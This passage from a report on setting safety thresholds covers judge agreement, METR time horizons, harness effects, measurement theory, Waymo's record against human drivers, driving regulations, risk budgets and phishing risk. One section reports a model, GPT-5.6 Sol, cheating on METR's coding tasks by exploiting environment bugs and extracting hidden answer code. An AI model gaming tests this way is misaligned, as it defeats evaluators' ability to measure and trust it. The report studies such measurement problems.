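Agreement among judge models is therefore evidence of reliability, not validity. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 models rated the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotyped associations and typically agreed with one another more than people did. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared how people and models rated online comments on ten items, such as insult, violence and hate speech. On hate speech, the models had their second-highest agreement with one another and their lowest agreement with the typical human rater. Models trained on similar text may well share the same misjudgements.

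Disagreement between raters limits how precise a pass mark can usefully be. Suppose two raters each read the same 1,000 replies from a chatbot. The first flags 20 as harmful and the second flags 30, with 15 replies on both lists. Their kappa is 0.59, which is respectable by the standards of these studies. The rate of harmful replies is 2 per cent according to the first rater and 3 per cent according to the second. It is 1.5 per cent if a reply counts only when both flag it, and 3.5 per cent if one flag is enough. With a pass mark of 2.5 per cent, the chatbot passes on the first rater's count and fails on the second's, and moving the mark to 2.4 or 2.6 per cent changes neither result.

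Random slips tend to cancel out in a large sample, but a rater who counts milder harm will flag more replies however many are read. Very low limits are even harder to check because false flags can outnumber correct ones. Suppose the limit is one harmful answer in 10,000 conversations. For a system at that limit, a judge that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations would flag about ten harmless ones for each harmful one.

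Comparisons between systems are more reliable than absolute scores. *RAG-Safety-Bench* found that its judges gave different absolute numbers but broadly consistent trends when averaged over many samples. In *Rating the Raters*, scores from humans alone and from models alone put 5,990 comments in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.92). A developer who keeps the same judge can therefore tell whether a new version of a chatbot is worse than the old one, but checking either version against a fixed limit requires the absolute score to be right too.

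### One model, several scores

Raters can disagree about how to score a model's behaviour, and even when a computer can check each result, the tester still has to decide what counts as a success and what equipment the model may use.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how well a model does software work by its "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a human needs to do the task. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

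When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts:

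| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest. Counting the attempts as failures suits an employer who wants work done within the rules, but it can understate ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Someone who worries about what the model can achieve by any means may prefer to count them as successes, though copying an answer from the test software is weak evidence that the model could do a similar job with no answer to copy. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR adds that the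 prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

If a regulator had set a limit of 40 hours, one working week, the model would have been under it by METR's standard rule and over it by either of the others. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of the level of self-improvement that OpenAI classes as "Critical". That conclusion may well be right, but METR based it little on the time horizon and mostly on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

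The test harness (the software around a model, including its tools, memory, time limits and scoring) made a similar difference in ARC-AGI-3, where there was no dispute about cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI designed both of these features for its models.

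GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter. With its reasoning setting at "none", it still scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores tripled when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed its conversations.

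According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores and considers each legitimate for a different purpose. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with its provider's own features. Standard conditions seem right for ranking models. To test a model against a limit on dangerous ability, testers should give it whatever features its users will have, even though its score may then rise each time the developer improves those features.

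### What a scale needs before it can support a limit

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, calls AI evaluation a "wild-west of largely incommensurable practices" and proposes a formal theory of measurement as a remedy. The paper outlines a research programme but does not provide a finished scale for safety or capability. It draws on metrology, which ties measurements of physical quantities to common standards, and on psychological testing, which infers traits such as intelligence from answers to test questions. It also uses the representational theory of measurement, which sets out when numbers can represent observed relations.

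The theory starts from comparisons such as "system A is at least as safe as system B". Numbers can represent these only if they are consistent, so that if A is at least as safe as B, and B as C, then A is at least as safe as C. Comparisons across several kinds of behaviour can break this rule. Suppose that three chatbots rank as follows for safety:

| | Medical advice | Fraud | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
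| Chatbot A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Chatbot B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Chatbot C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Suppose AI system A is safer than B in two of three areas, B is safer than C in two, and C is safer than A in two. No single safety score can agree with all these comparisons. Perrier suggests that partial or multi-dimensional orderings might be necessary in such cases, which would mean setting several limits instead of one.

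Consistent comparisons are enough for an order, but some limits need more. Measurement theorists distinguish four types of scale by how far someone could change the numbers without losing information. Perrier's examples suggest what a limit could mean on each:

| Scale | Example for AI | What a limit could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Type of network design | Nothing, because the categories have no order |
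| Ordinal | Place on a leaderboard | No worse than a chosen reference system |
| Interval | Capability score from a statistical model | A fixed level, though the zero is arbitrary |
| Ratio | Energy used in training | A fixed amount, and "half as much" makes sense |

Ratings of harm are usually ordinal. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, a 4 is worse than a 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so averages of these ratings are unreliable. If one chatbot gives four replies rated 2, its average is 2. If another gives three replies rated 1 and one rated 4, its average is 1.75, and it looks safer. If the worst category counts as 10 instead of 4, the order of severity stays the same, but the second chatbot's average rises to 3.25, and it looks more dangerous. Whether a chatbot met a limit on its average rating would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

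Psychologists have worked on a similar problem for a century, since nobody can observe intelligence directly either. In item response theory, they use many people's answers to estimate each person's ability θ and each question's difficulty *b*. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the chance of a correct answer as 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)). A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance, and one whose ability is a point higher has a 73 per cent chance. METR's time horizon works in much the same way but measures difficulty in human working time, a unit that outsiders understand. The GPT-5.6 Sol case suggests that a unit is of limited use until testers have also settled what counts as success.

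Evaluators can use the same mathematics to estimate each rater's severity and subtract it. *Rating the Raters* applied it to 34 model-based raters and found that severity correlated moderately (0.52) with a model's general capability. Switching to a more capable rater could therefore shift a safety score even if the system under test hasn't changed. A single correction for each rater wouldn't be enough, because the ratings also depended on which rater scored which system.

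Psychological testing relies on conditions that AI systems often don't meet. A person's ability changes slowly, while a developer can retrain a model between testing and release. Psychologists also look for measurement invariance, which means that a score has the same meaning in different groups and settings. Perrier wants the same for AI, but a model whose score rises from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent when the harness changes has no single score to compare with a limit. Testers can fix the harness and the scoring rule in advance, as a steel laboratory fixes the temperature, but the limit then applies only under those conditions.

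A scale could meet all these conditions and still not show which scores are dangerous. To determine that, a regulator needs to know how scores relate to harm, as the dose-response curve does for radiation. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, looked for such links in 257 academic papers containing 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy. Only 213 measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those came with any discussion of thresholds. One rule practitioners use is that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the most advantaged group's, but Rismani and colleagues describe it as a heuristic.

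One review of papers collected up to February 2024 found no case in which researchers had linked a measurement of one component, such as a model or its output, to harm that users later experienced. Newer work may have filled part of this gap. The review discusses the HONEST score, which is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. The score doesn't measure how many people read those completions or what happened to the people who did.

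## Using human performance as the reference level

When nobody knows which scores are dangerous, a regulator can instead require a system to do no worse than the human it replaces. The regulator then does not have to work out how much harm a given score causes. Developers of self-driving cars have tried this approach harder than anyone else, and they can use decades of police data on human crashes, whereas most AI developers lack a comparable record of human performance.

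### Positive risk balance

In 2017 an ethics commission of the German transport ministry said that licensing automated cars was justifiable only if they were expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which it called a positive balance of risks. Koopman and Widen (2024) write in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that the German car industry in particular has since made positive risk balance its guide to acceptable safety.

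The rule gives a numerical threshold only after somebody has chosen which humans, roads, cars and kinds of harm to count. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. An automated car that drove no better than a person but kept to the safest roads could therefore look several times safer than the state's average driver.

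The human reference level also depends on the car. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated car with 10 per cent fewer deaths than the human average, entirely because it has automatic emergency braking that older cars lack. This car is more dangerous with the computer driving than with a person at the wheel, but comparing it with the average car hides this. Insurance data cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) give a partial indication of the size of this effect. Driverless taxis run by the American company Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than people in the latest cars. By those figures, people in the latest cars have about a fifth fewer injury claims than the average driver.

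The reference level also depends on which drivers are counted. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and a Streetsblog USA (2026) headline called the human safety bar "way too low". A sober, attentive driver would be a stricter standard, but nobody can calculate that driver's crash rate because, although the police record which drivers in crashes were drunk, no one records how many miles sober people drive. Waymo gives this as a reason for comparing its cars with all local drivers. In simulations, where mileage isn't needed, it uses a stricter model driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict".

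Even with a perfect baseline for human performance, someone must still decide how much safer the machine should be. Koopman and Widen cite a report by the research organisation RAND that popularised the view that a 10 per cent improvement is enough to justify deployment. They also cite a survey-based study in which people judged a machine four to five times as safe as a human to be tolerable, and one a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable. Across these margins, the allowed harm ranges from 90 per cent of the human level down to 1 per cent.

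### Waymo's record against human drivers

By June 2026 Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimated how many crashes average local drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
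| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the reductions Waymo published. The intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes and treat the human rate as exact, although it is also uncertain. Waymo counted crashes regardless of fault, excluded freeways, and gave more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

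The least reliable part of the human injury rate is the allowance for unreported crashes. Waymo raised the rate to include them, using a federal estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The difference hardly matters for Waymo, whose rate is far below the human rate either way. But a rival with 3 injury crashes per million miles would do better than the corrected human rate of 3.8 and worse than the uncorrected rate of 2.6.

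The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, handled the same problem differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read operators' accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They concluded that such a person would or might have reported 22 per cent of them. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers.

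Whether Waymo looks safer or less safe than human drivers depends on the judgement about reporting. Human drivers would have had about 200 police-reported crashes over that distance. Operators, however, had to report almost any contact, and Waymo's driverless cars probably accounted for around 350 of the reports in the sample. If Teoh and colleagues had counted them all, Waymo's crash rate would have looked about 75 per cent higher than that of human drivers. Leaving out minor bumps is clearly fairer, since people don't report theirs, but it relies on three researchers' reading of short descriptions written by the operators.

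The results also vary by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. It was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent police reporting.

A driverless taxi is often empty, so there are fewer people in it to hurt, which also complicates the comparison with human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found nobody on board in 52 per cent of driverless crashes across all operators. Empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the apparent gap in injury severity between automated and human crashes. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in crashes that deploy airbags is about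 as large as its reduction in injuries. This makes it unlikely that empty cars explain most of the difference.

Finally, the human reference level changes over time. In the March 2026 edition of its data, Waymo put the human rate of serious-injury crashes at 0.23 per million miles, and three months later it put the rate at 0.21. The most likely reason is that its cars had spread into places where people crash less, which gave those places more weight in the average. A threshold of "no worse than a human" would have become about 9% stricter without anyone deciding to change it.

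### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo uses twelve criteria to decide whether to approve new software, rather than approving it simply because it beats the human crash rate. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes these criteria. According to Waymo's safety page, the crash comparison isn't meant to establish what is safe enough.

Two of Waymo's criteria compare the software directly with people. In collision avoidance testing, Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users start and checks whether the software does better or worse than a reference driver such as NIEON. For predicted collision risk, it estimates crashes per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with an adjusted human rate. Other criteria set target rates for stopping in the wrong place or breaking traffic rules. Several concern the development process,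 such as whether engineers have finished the planned hazard analyses and closed the serious issues they found.

Favarò and colleagues do not state the targets. They think industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks, but should first settle which metrics can be used to add up the remaining risk. At Waymo, the experts who run each method propose its targets, a committee of senior managers reviews them, and a safety board makes the final decision. No criterion automatically outranks the others. The board combines the results by judgement because the company cannot yet add up such different risks in one figure.

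The board can also approve a release with limits, such as excluding dense fog, capping the number of miles, or starting with part of the fleet. This is a sensible way to manage uncertainty, but it means that outsiders can see what Waymo considers without knowing what result would have stopped a release. A regulator therefore could not copy the process and expect to reach the same verdict.

### A careful driver as a formula

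Regulators defined careful driving in physical quantities for one manoeuvre in UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. The first version, adopted in 2020, applied at up to 60 km/h. Amendments adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes.

The manoeuvre is a cut-in, in which a slower vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. The time to collision is the gap divided by the difference in speed, or how long it would take to hit the other vehicle if neither changed speed. The system must avoid a crash if, when the other vehicle enters the lane, the time to collision exceeds

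*v* ÷ 12 + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the speed difference in metres per second. The 12 is twice a braking rate of 6 m/s². With a speed difference of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the formula works like this:

1. The car carries on for 0.35 seconds before braking takes effect, and the gap shrinks by 3.5 metres.
2. It then brakes at a steady 6 m/s². It needs another 10² ÷ 12 = 8.3 metres to slow to the other vehicle's speed.
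3. The car therefore needs a gap of 11.8 metres, which at 10 m/s is a time to collision of 1.18 seconds.

If the gap is shorter, the rule doesn't require the car to avoid the crash. The requirement also applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds, so that the system has a fair chance to detect it.

The regulation's guidance includes a model of a competent and careful human driver, which helps determine which crashes are preventable. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, then another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking, a deceleration of 0.774 g. Most of these figures come from Japanese research on drivers.

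Several things made the reduction possible. Everyone agrees that the right outcome is not to hit the other car. Distance, speed and braking can all be measured, and simple physics connects them. Researchers had already timed human reactions. Pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming traffic are also kept off this type of road, so a tester can stage the whole situation on a track with a dummy car.

The formula covers reaction, but much of careful driving is anticipation. A good driver notices a queue building in the next lane and eases off before anyone pulls out. Koopman and Widen want automated cars to have this kind of defensive skill. They describe a robotaxi that turned across the path of a speeding car because that car was in a turn-only lane, then stopped in its way when the car did not turn. The robotaxi would have avoided the crash by waiting a few seconds for the other car to pass. No regulator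 has a formula for when to wait at a city junction, where the answer depends on guesses about what other people will do.

### Whether the total should decide

Koopman and Widen agree that automated cars must cause less harm than human drivers, but argue that a lower total is not enough, partly because it matters who gets hurt. They quote a researcher's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but the pedestrians never agreed to the exchange and get nothing from it. In another example, total deaths halve, but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus.

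They also argue that a good average safety record does not excuse negligence. A court considers whether a driver ran a particular red light, regardless of how many crashes the driver avoided in other years. They write that someone who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They would hold a computer driver to the same standard and make the manufacturer responsible.

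Their other concern is that automated cars can fail together. Human drivers make mistakes mostly independently, whereas a faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic lights can affect hundreds of automated cars at once. Suppose an update goes to 3,000 cars overnight and causes a serious crash in 1 per cent of them before engineers withdraw it. That would be 30 serious crashes in a day, ten times as many as Waymo has recorded in its whole driverless history. A good average safety record before the update would not have predicted these crashes.

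People who would set the threshold by lives saved can argue strongly that delay also causes deaths. In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, cars that were 10 per cent safer and did all the driving would save 4,000 people annually. Each year spent perfecting them would therefore mean 4,000 avoidable deaths, though nobody could identify the people who would have been saved. Waymo cites the RAND study to support this argument. In the study's model, deploying a slightly safer system early could prevent more harm than waiting years for a much safer one. In a July 2026 statement carried by CDOT's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, similarly complained that automated vehicles are expected to be flawless while road deaths involving human drivers are quietly accepted.

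The reply assumes that somebody knows the cars are 10 per cent safer. Koopman and Widen point out that Americans drive about 74 million miles per road death, so it would take years to detect a small reduction in deaths from early fleets. Regulators would have to decide based on a forecast, and current road users would bear the risk if it was wrong.

On current figures, the dispute is less pressing for Waymo. Its injury crashes are down by 93 per cent for pedestrians, 86 per cent for cyclists and 82 per cent for motorcyclists, so none of these groups has been put at greater risk to make passengers safer. The same comparison can't be made for smaller groups, such as firefighters at a crash scene or children near schools, because there is no human crash rate per mile for those encounters. Teoh and colleagues report that federal investigators are examining one such case, in which a Waymo car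 struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

The two sides would disagree about a car that was only slightly better than people. Koopman and Widen seem right that the total should not be the only test, since it can't be measured soon enough and doesn't show whether failures are clustered. But their conditions need limits too. They ask for "vanishingly small" amounts of negligent driving, which is no easier to turn into a pass mark than careful driving was.

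### Why a driving test is not enough

People don't have to prove a low crash rate before they drive. In Britain, a learner must pass a theory test and then drive with an examiner for about 40 minutes, making no more than 15 minor faults and no serious ones. An automated car could take the same exam, but the exam may not be an adequate test of its safety.

A forty-minute driving exam in town covers perhaps 13 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, roughly 20,000 times that distance. The exam works because the examiner can take most of the candidate's abilities for granted. A candidate who stops properly for one pedestrian will also recognise a pedestrian who is wearing a raincoat or carrying a ladder, and wants to avoid a fatal crash. The exam only has to check the few skills that people don't already share, such as using mirrors and controlling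 the car.

An automated car may lack the human abilities that a driving test doesn't check. The German traffic sign classifier would have passed any exam held on a dry day, but it failed in simulated heavy rain. People also read signs less well in the rain, but an examiner knows roughly how much worse they get.

Crash records give some evidence that automated cars tend to have different types of crashes from human drivers. Jang compared the mix of crash types in American reports from 2021 to 2024, a method that needs no mileage figures and so can include every operator. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for automated cars than for human drivers, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. For turns across another vehicle's path, the range was 0.23 to 0.46. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit another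 vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, whereas the two are equally common for human drivers.

Jang classified the crashes with a language model that matched the official coding only 74 per cent of the time. The single-vehicle result holds after correcting for those errors, but the turning result is less certain. Most of the cars belonged to Waymo, so the pattern may not hold for other companies. Waymo's own figures show a similar pattern, with front-to-rear crashes making up almost half of its injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers.

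These differences mostly favour the automated cars, but they make it harder to design a test. A test based on common human mistakes would mainly cover things the car does well. Examiners first have to find out where the particular software fails, and those failures may change after a major update.

If a regulator wrongly approves a piece of driving software, every car that runs it has the same fault, whereas an examiner who wrongly passes a learner puts only one more bad driver on the road. Because the copies are identical, testing one also tests the rest, and engineers can correct a mistake across the fleet overnight. But because the software changes, its approval goes out of date sooner than a driver's licence. Waymo's record of 271 million miles combines many software versions, because splitting it by version would leave too few crashes to compare.

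### Human baselines for language models

Evaluators also compare language models with people, but without police records they have to recruit the people themselves, and the results depend heavily on whom they recruit. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions published in 2020, ordinary online workers got 34.5 per cent right. The score for experts was an estimate of about 89.8 per cent, based partly on the marks of top candidates in real exams and partly on guesswork. A model scoring 60 per cent would have been well above human level by the first figure and well below it by the second. Leading models have since passed both.

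Human completion time is no more reliable a baseline than human accuracy. METR measures time horizons in human working hours, so the results depend on who is timed. On a few problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A limit of 40 hours of contractor time could therefore correspond to about two to eight hours for someone who knows the code. Either group can be the right baseline, contractors for questions about replacing a freelancer and maintainers for questions about replacing staff.

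There is hardly any data on how often pharmacists, teachers or friends give harmful answers in conversation. Evaluators who tried to collect it would face the same disagreements about what counts as harmful as they would with a chatbot. It is also unclear which alternative to compare a chatbot with. Someone who asks one about painkillers at night might otherwise have called a helpline, searched the web or asked nobody, and each of these would give a different reference level.

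## Deriving a pass mark from an acceptable level of harm

A regulator without a usable human baseline can decide how much harm to tolerate, trace how the system's errors could cause that harm, and calculate how many errors the system may make. Aviation regulators worked down from accidents to pumps and valves in much the same way. For a traffic sign reader, this method provides a reason for choosing one pass mark over another, which the German audit lacked.

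### From injuries back to misread signs

Imagine a car that sets its own speed from the signs it reads, and take four invented figures:

- Misread signs may cause at most one serious injury in 10 million hours of driving.
- The car passes 20 signs an hour.
- One misreading in 100 causes an unsafe speed. The rest do no harm, for example because the car mistakes a 70 for a 60 or is stuck behind a lorry.
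- One case of unsafe speed in 10,000 causes a serious injury.

At 30 miles an hour, the human drivers in Waymo's comparison would have about 63 crashes with serious injuries in 10 million hours. The limit sounds strict by that standard, but misread signs should get only a small share of the total because there are many other ways to crash.

If *e* is the share of signs that the car misreads, the calculation goes like this:

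1. The car misreads 20 × *e* signs an hour.
2. It reaches an unsafe speed 20 × *e* × 0.01 = 0.2*e* times an hour.
3. It causes 0.2*e* × 0.0001 = 0.00002*e* serious injuries an hour.
4. The limit is 0.0000001 an hour, so *e* = 0.0000001 ÷ 0.00002 = 0.005.

The car can therefore misread at most 0.5 per cent of signs, or one every ten hours, so the pass mark is 99.5 per cent. On these figures, the German team's pass mark of 90 per cent would allow 20 times the tolerable number of injuries.

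Anyone can count signs from a moving car. The chance that a misreading causes an unsafe speed is much harder to pin down, because it depends on the roads, the traffic, the car's other sensors and which signs it confuses. An estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction:

| Chance that a misreading causes unsafe speed | Errors allowed | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 95% |
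| 1% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 99.95% |

A pass mark of 95 per cent allows the car to misread one sign every hour, while 99.95 per cent allows one every 100 hours. The German classifier scored more than 99 per cent on ordinary pictures, so it would pass at 95 per cent but might not at 99.5.

The chance that unsafe speed causes a serious injury is uncertain too. Police records show how many people were hurt by speeding drivers, but not how often drivers went too fast without hurting anyone. If both estimates are wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the pass mark could be anywhere from 50 to 99.995 per cent.

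The calculation also assumes that errors are independent of one another and of the conditions that make them dangerous. Clustering alone does not change the average number of injuries, but the average rises if misreadings cluster where they are most likely to cause injury. Suppose it rains for a tenth of the driving time, and the car misreads 0.1 per cent of signs in the dry and 4.1 per cent in the rain. The average is 0.5 per cent, so the car just meets the mark. If unsafe speed is five times as likely to injure someone on a wet road, with the average across all conditions still one in 10,000, the car causes about three times the tolerable number of injuries, even though all four averages in the original calculation are still correct. A separate pass mark for rain would catch the problem, but only if someone had identified rain as a condition to test separately.

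An hourly rate also leaves out the size of the fleet. Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk?* (2025), a preview of a conference talk, considers a driver assistance system with a rate of one death per billion hours. If 100,000 cars each use it for 1,000 hours, the total is 100 million hours, and the chance of at least one death is about 10 per cent. At the invented limit for the sign reader, the same fleet would cause ten serious injuries. Fraunhofer finds that such rates don't fit the field records of mature safety-critical systems in cars, and proposes a rule called "effectively no fleet incidents". It requires critical events to be so unlikely that the manufacturer expects none in the whole fleet over the product's lifetime.

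To apply the rule, engineers count violations of safety requirements and weight them by how critical they are. One option is to count a violation at level D of ISO 26262 as one and divide by ten for each level below, so that a thousand violations at level A equal one at level D. The rule avoids the need to name a tolerable number of injuries, but somebody still has to decide how small a chance of injury counts as expecting none. Experts usually set the weights by judgement, and Fraunhofer accepts that the method may be unusable where they have no reasonable basis for that judgement.

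### A budget for every kind of collision

Misread signs are one of many sources of danger, and a car needs a limit for all of them together. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to set this limit and divide it up. Several of them worked for companies developing automated cars.

Warg and colleagues were trying to replace a step in ISO 26262 in which engineers list the situations where a fault could hurt someone. For an automated car the list is practically endless, and how often the car meets each situation depends on how it drives. They describe a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s². A human driver who expects full braking may hit a pedestrian, but an automated car that has detected the fault can slow down and keep more distance, so that it rarely needs to brake harder than that. An engineer who used data from human drivers to estimate how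 often the automated car makes emergency stops would therefore get the wrong figure.

The risk norm therefore starts from outcomes. It sorts them into classes by severity and gives each class a budget, the highest frequency at which that outcome may occur. Engineers then divide all possible incidents into types, such as "collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at under 10 km/h", and estimate how each type contributes to each class. If *f*ⱼₖ is the frequency with which incident type *k* leads to outcome *j*, and *F*ⱼ is the budget for that outcome, the car meets the norm when

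Σₖ *f*ⱼₖ < *F*ⱼ for every *j*.

The table gives an example, per million hours, for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. Warg and colleagues made up the 70:30 split between light and moderate injuries in slow collisions as an illustration, and the other figures are invented for this report.

| | Light injuries | Moderate injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow collisions (under 10 km/h): 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
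| Faster collisions (10 to 70 km/h): 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Total | 7.5 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| Budget | 10 | 4 | 0.2 |

The car exceeds its budget for moderate injuries. Its designers could reduce slow collisions from 10 to 8 per million hours, which lowers moderate injuries to 3.8, or halve the faster collisions, which lowers them to 3.7. Either change satisfies the norm, though halving the faster collisions would also halve the deaths. The limit on each incident type becomes a safety requirement, such as keeping slow collisions below 8 per million hours.

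An advantage of this approach is that every possible collision belongs to exactly one type, so engineers cannot leave one out by failing to imagine the situation that leads to it. They can also add up frequencies, which they can't do with the letter grades in ISO 26262. Warg and colleagues point out that, under that standard, thousands of pieces of software can inherit level A from a single requirement, and the whole still counts as level A even though each piece might cause a violation.

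However, the norm limits only how often the car may hit a cyclist. Designers must work out for themselves how many misread signs or missed cyclists that allows. The doubtful 1 per cent in the sign reader's calculation is still there, but it is now part of the design instead of the safety requirement, so engineers can work to reduce it. If they make the car check each sign against a map, for example, a misreading is less likely to cause an unsafe speed, and the camera's pass mark can be lower.

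*A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea by turning limits on accidents, injuries and deaths into constraints on how the car drives. The constraints also reflect what the car can do, the conditions outside, and statistics on how other road users behave. In a simulated case, a pedestrian steps into the road while another vehicle follows close behind. Braking hard protects the pedestrian but risks a rear-end collision, so the car needs limits at several levels of injury to balance the two risks. The framework depends on good statistics for how often pedestrians step into the road.

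Someone also has to divide the budget fairly. Warg and colleagues observe that if a car's designers found children harder to avoid than adults, the car could meet a low limit on deaths even if all the victims were children, which hardly anyone would accept. They also leave the size of the budgets open, describing the upper limit as political. They expect controversy over a document that in effect permits killing and injuring a stated number of people per hour, but reply that existing standards already do this less visibly.

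### Phishing and the chain from model to crime

It is harder to trace how an AI system's error leads to harm when the harm also depends on what a criminal does. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to trace this path. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that show which variables influence which others. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. When new evidence changes one probability, a program recalculates the others.

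Their case study is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money. The paper, from the University of California, Berkeley, collects figures that could go into such a network:

- In one experiment, 54 per cent of people clicked on links in messages that an AI system had researched and written. Human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing messages achieved 12 per cent.
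- In the same study, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25 per cent of phishing messages without a false alarm.
- An industry group counted 1,130,393 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, compared with 274,681 in the same quarter of 2020.

The network that Jackson and colleagues draw is only illustrative, and they don't calculate a threshold from it. A small part of the calculation shows why it would be difficult. Suppose criminals send 1,000 messages written by AI. If nobody has the detector, 540 people click. If everybody has it, about 27 messages get through and 15 people click. The result in between depends on how many mailboxes the detector protects:

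| Mailboxes with the detector | Clicks per 1,000 AI-written messages |
|---|---|
| None | 540 |
| 50% | 277 |
| 80% | 120 |
| All | 15 |

Ordinary messages sent to unprotected mailboxes would get 120 clicks. AI-written phishing from the same model could therefore be four and a half times as effective as that or only an eighth as effective. Jackson and colleagues say that defences still need a realistic assessment of their cost and of how likely people are to apply them properly. The detection rate may also fall once criminals start testing their messages against the detector.

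The number of attacks roughly quadrupled in five years, but it's unclear how much AI contributed. The count starts more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and the totals don't show how many messages AI wrote.

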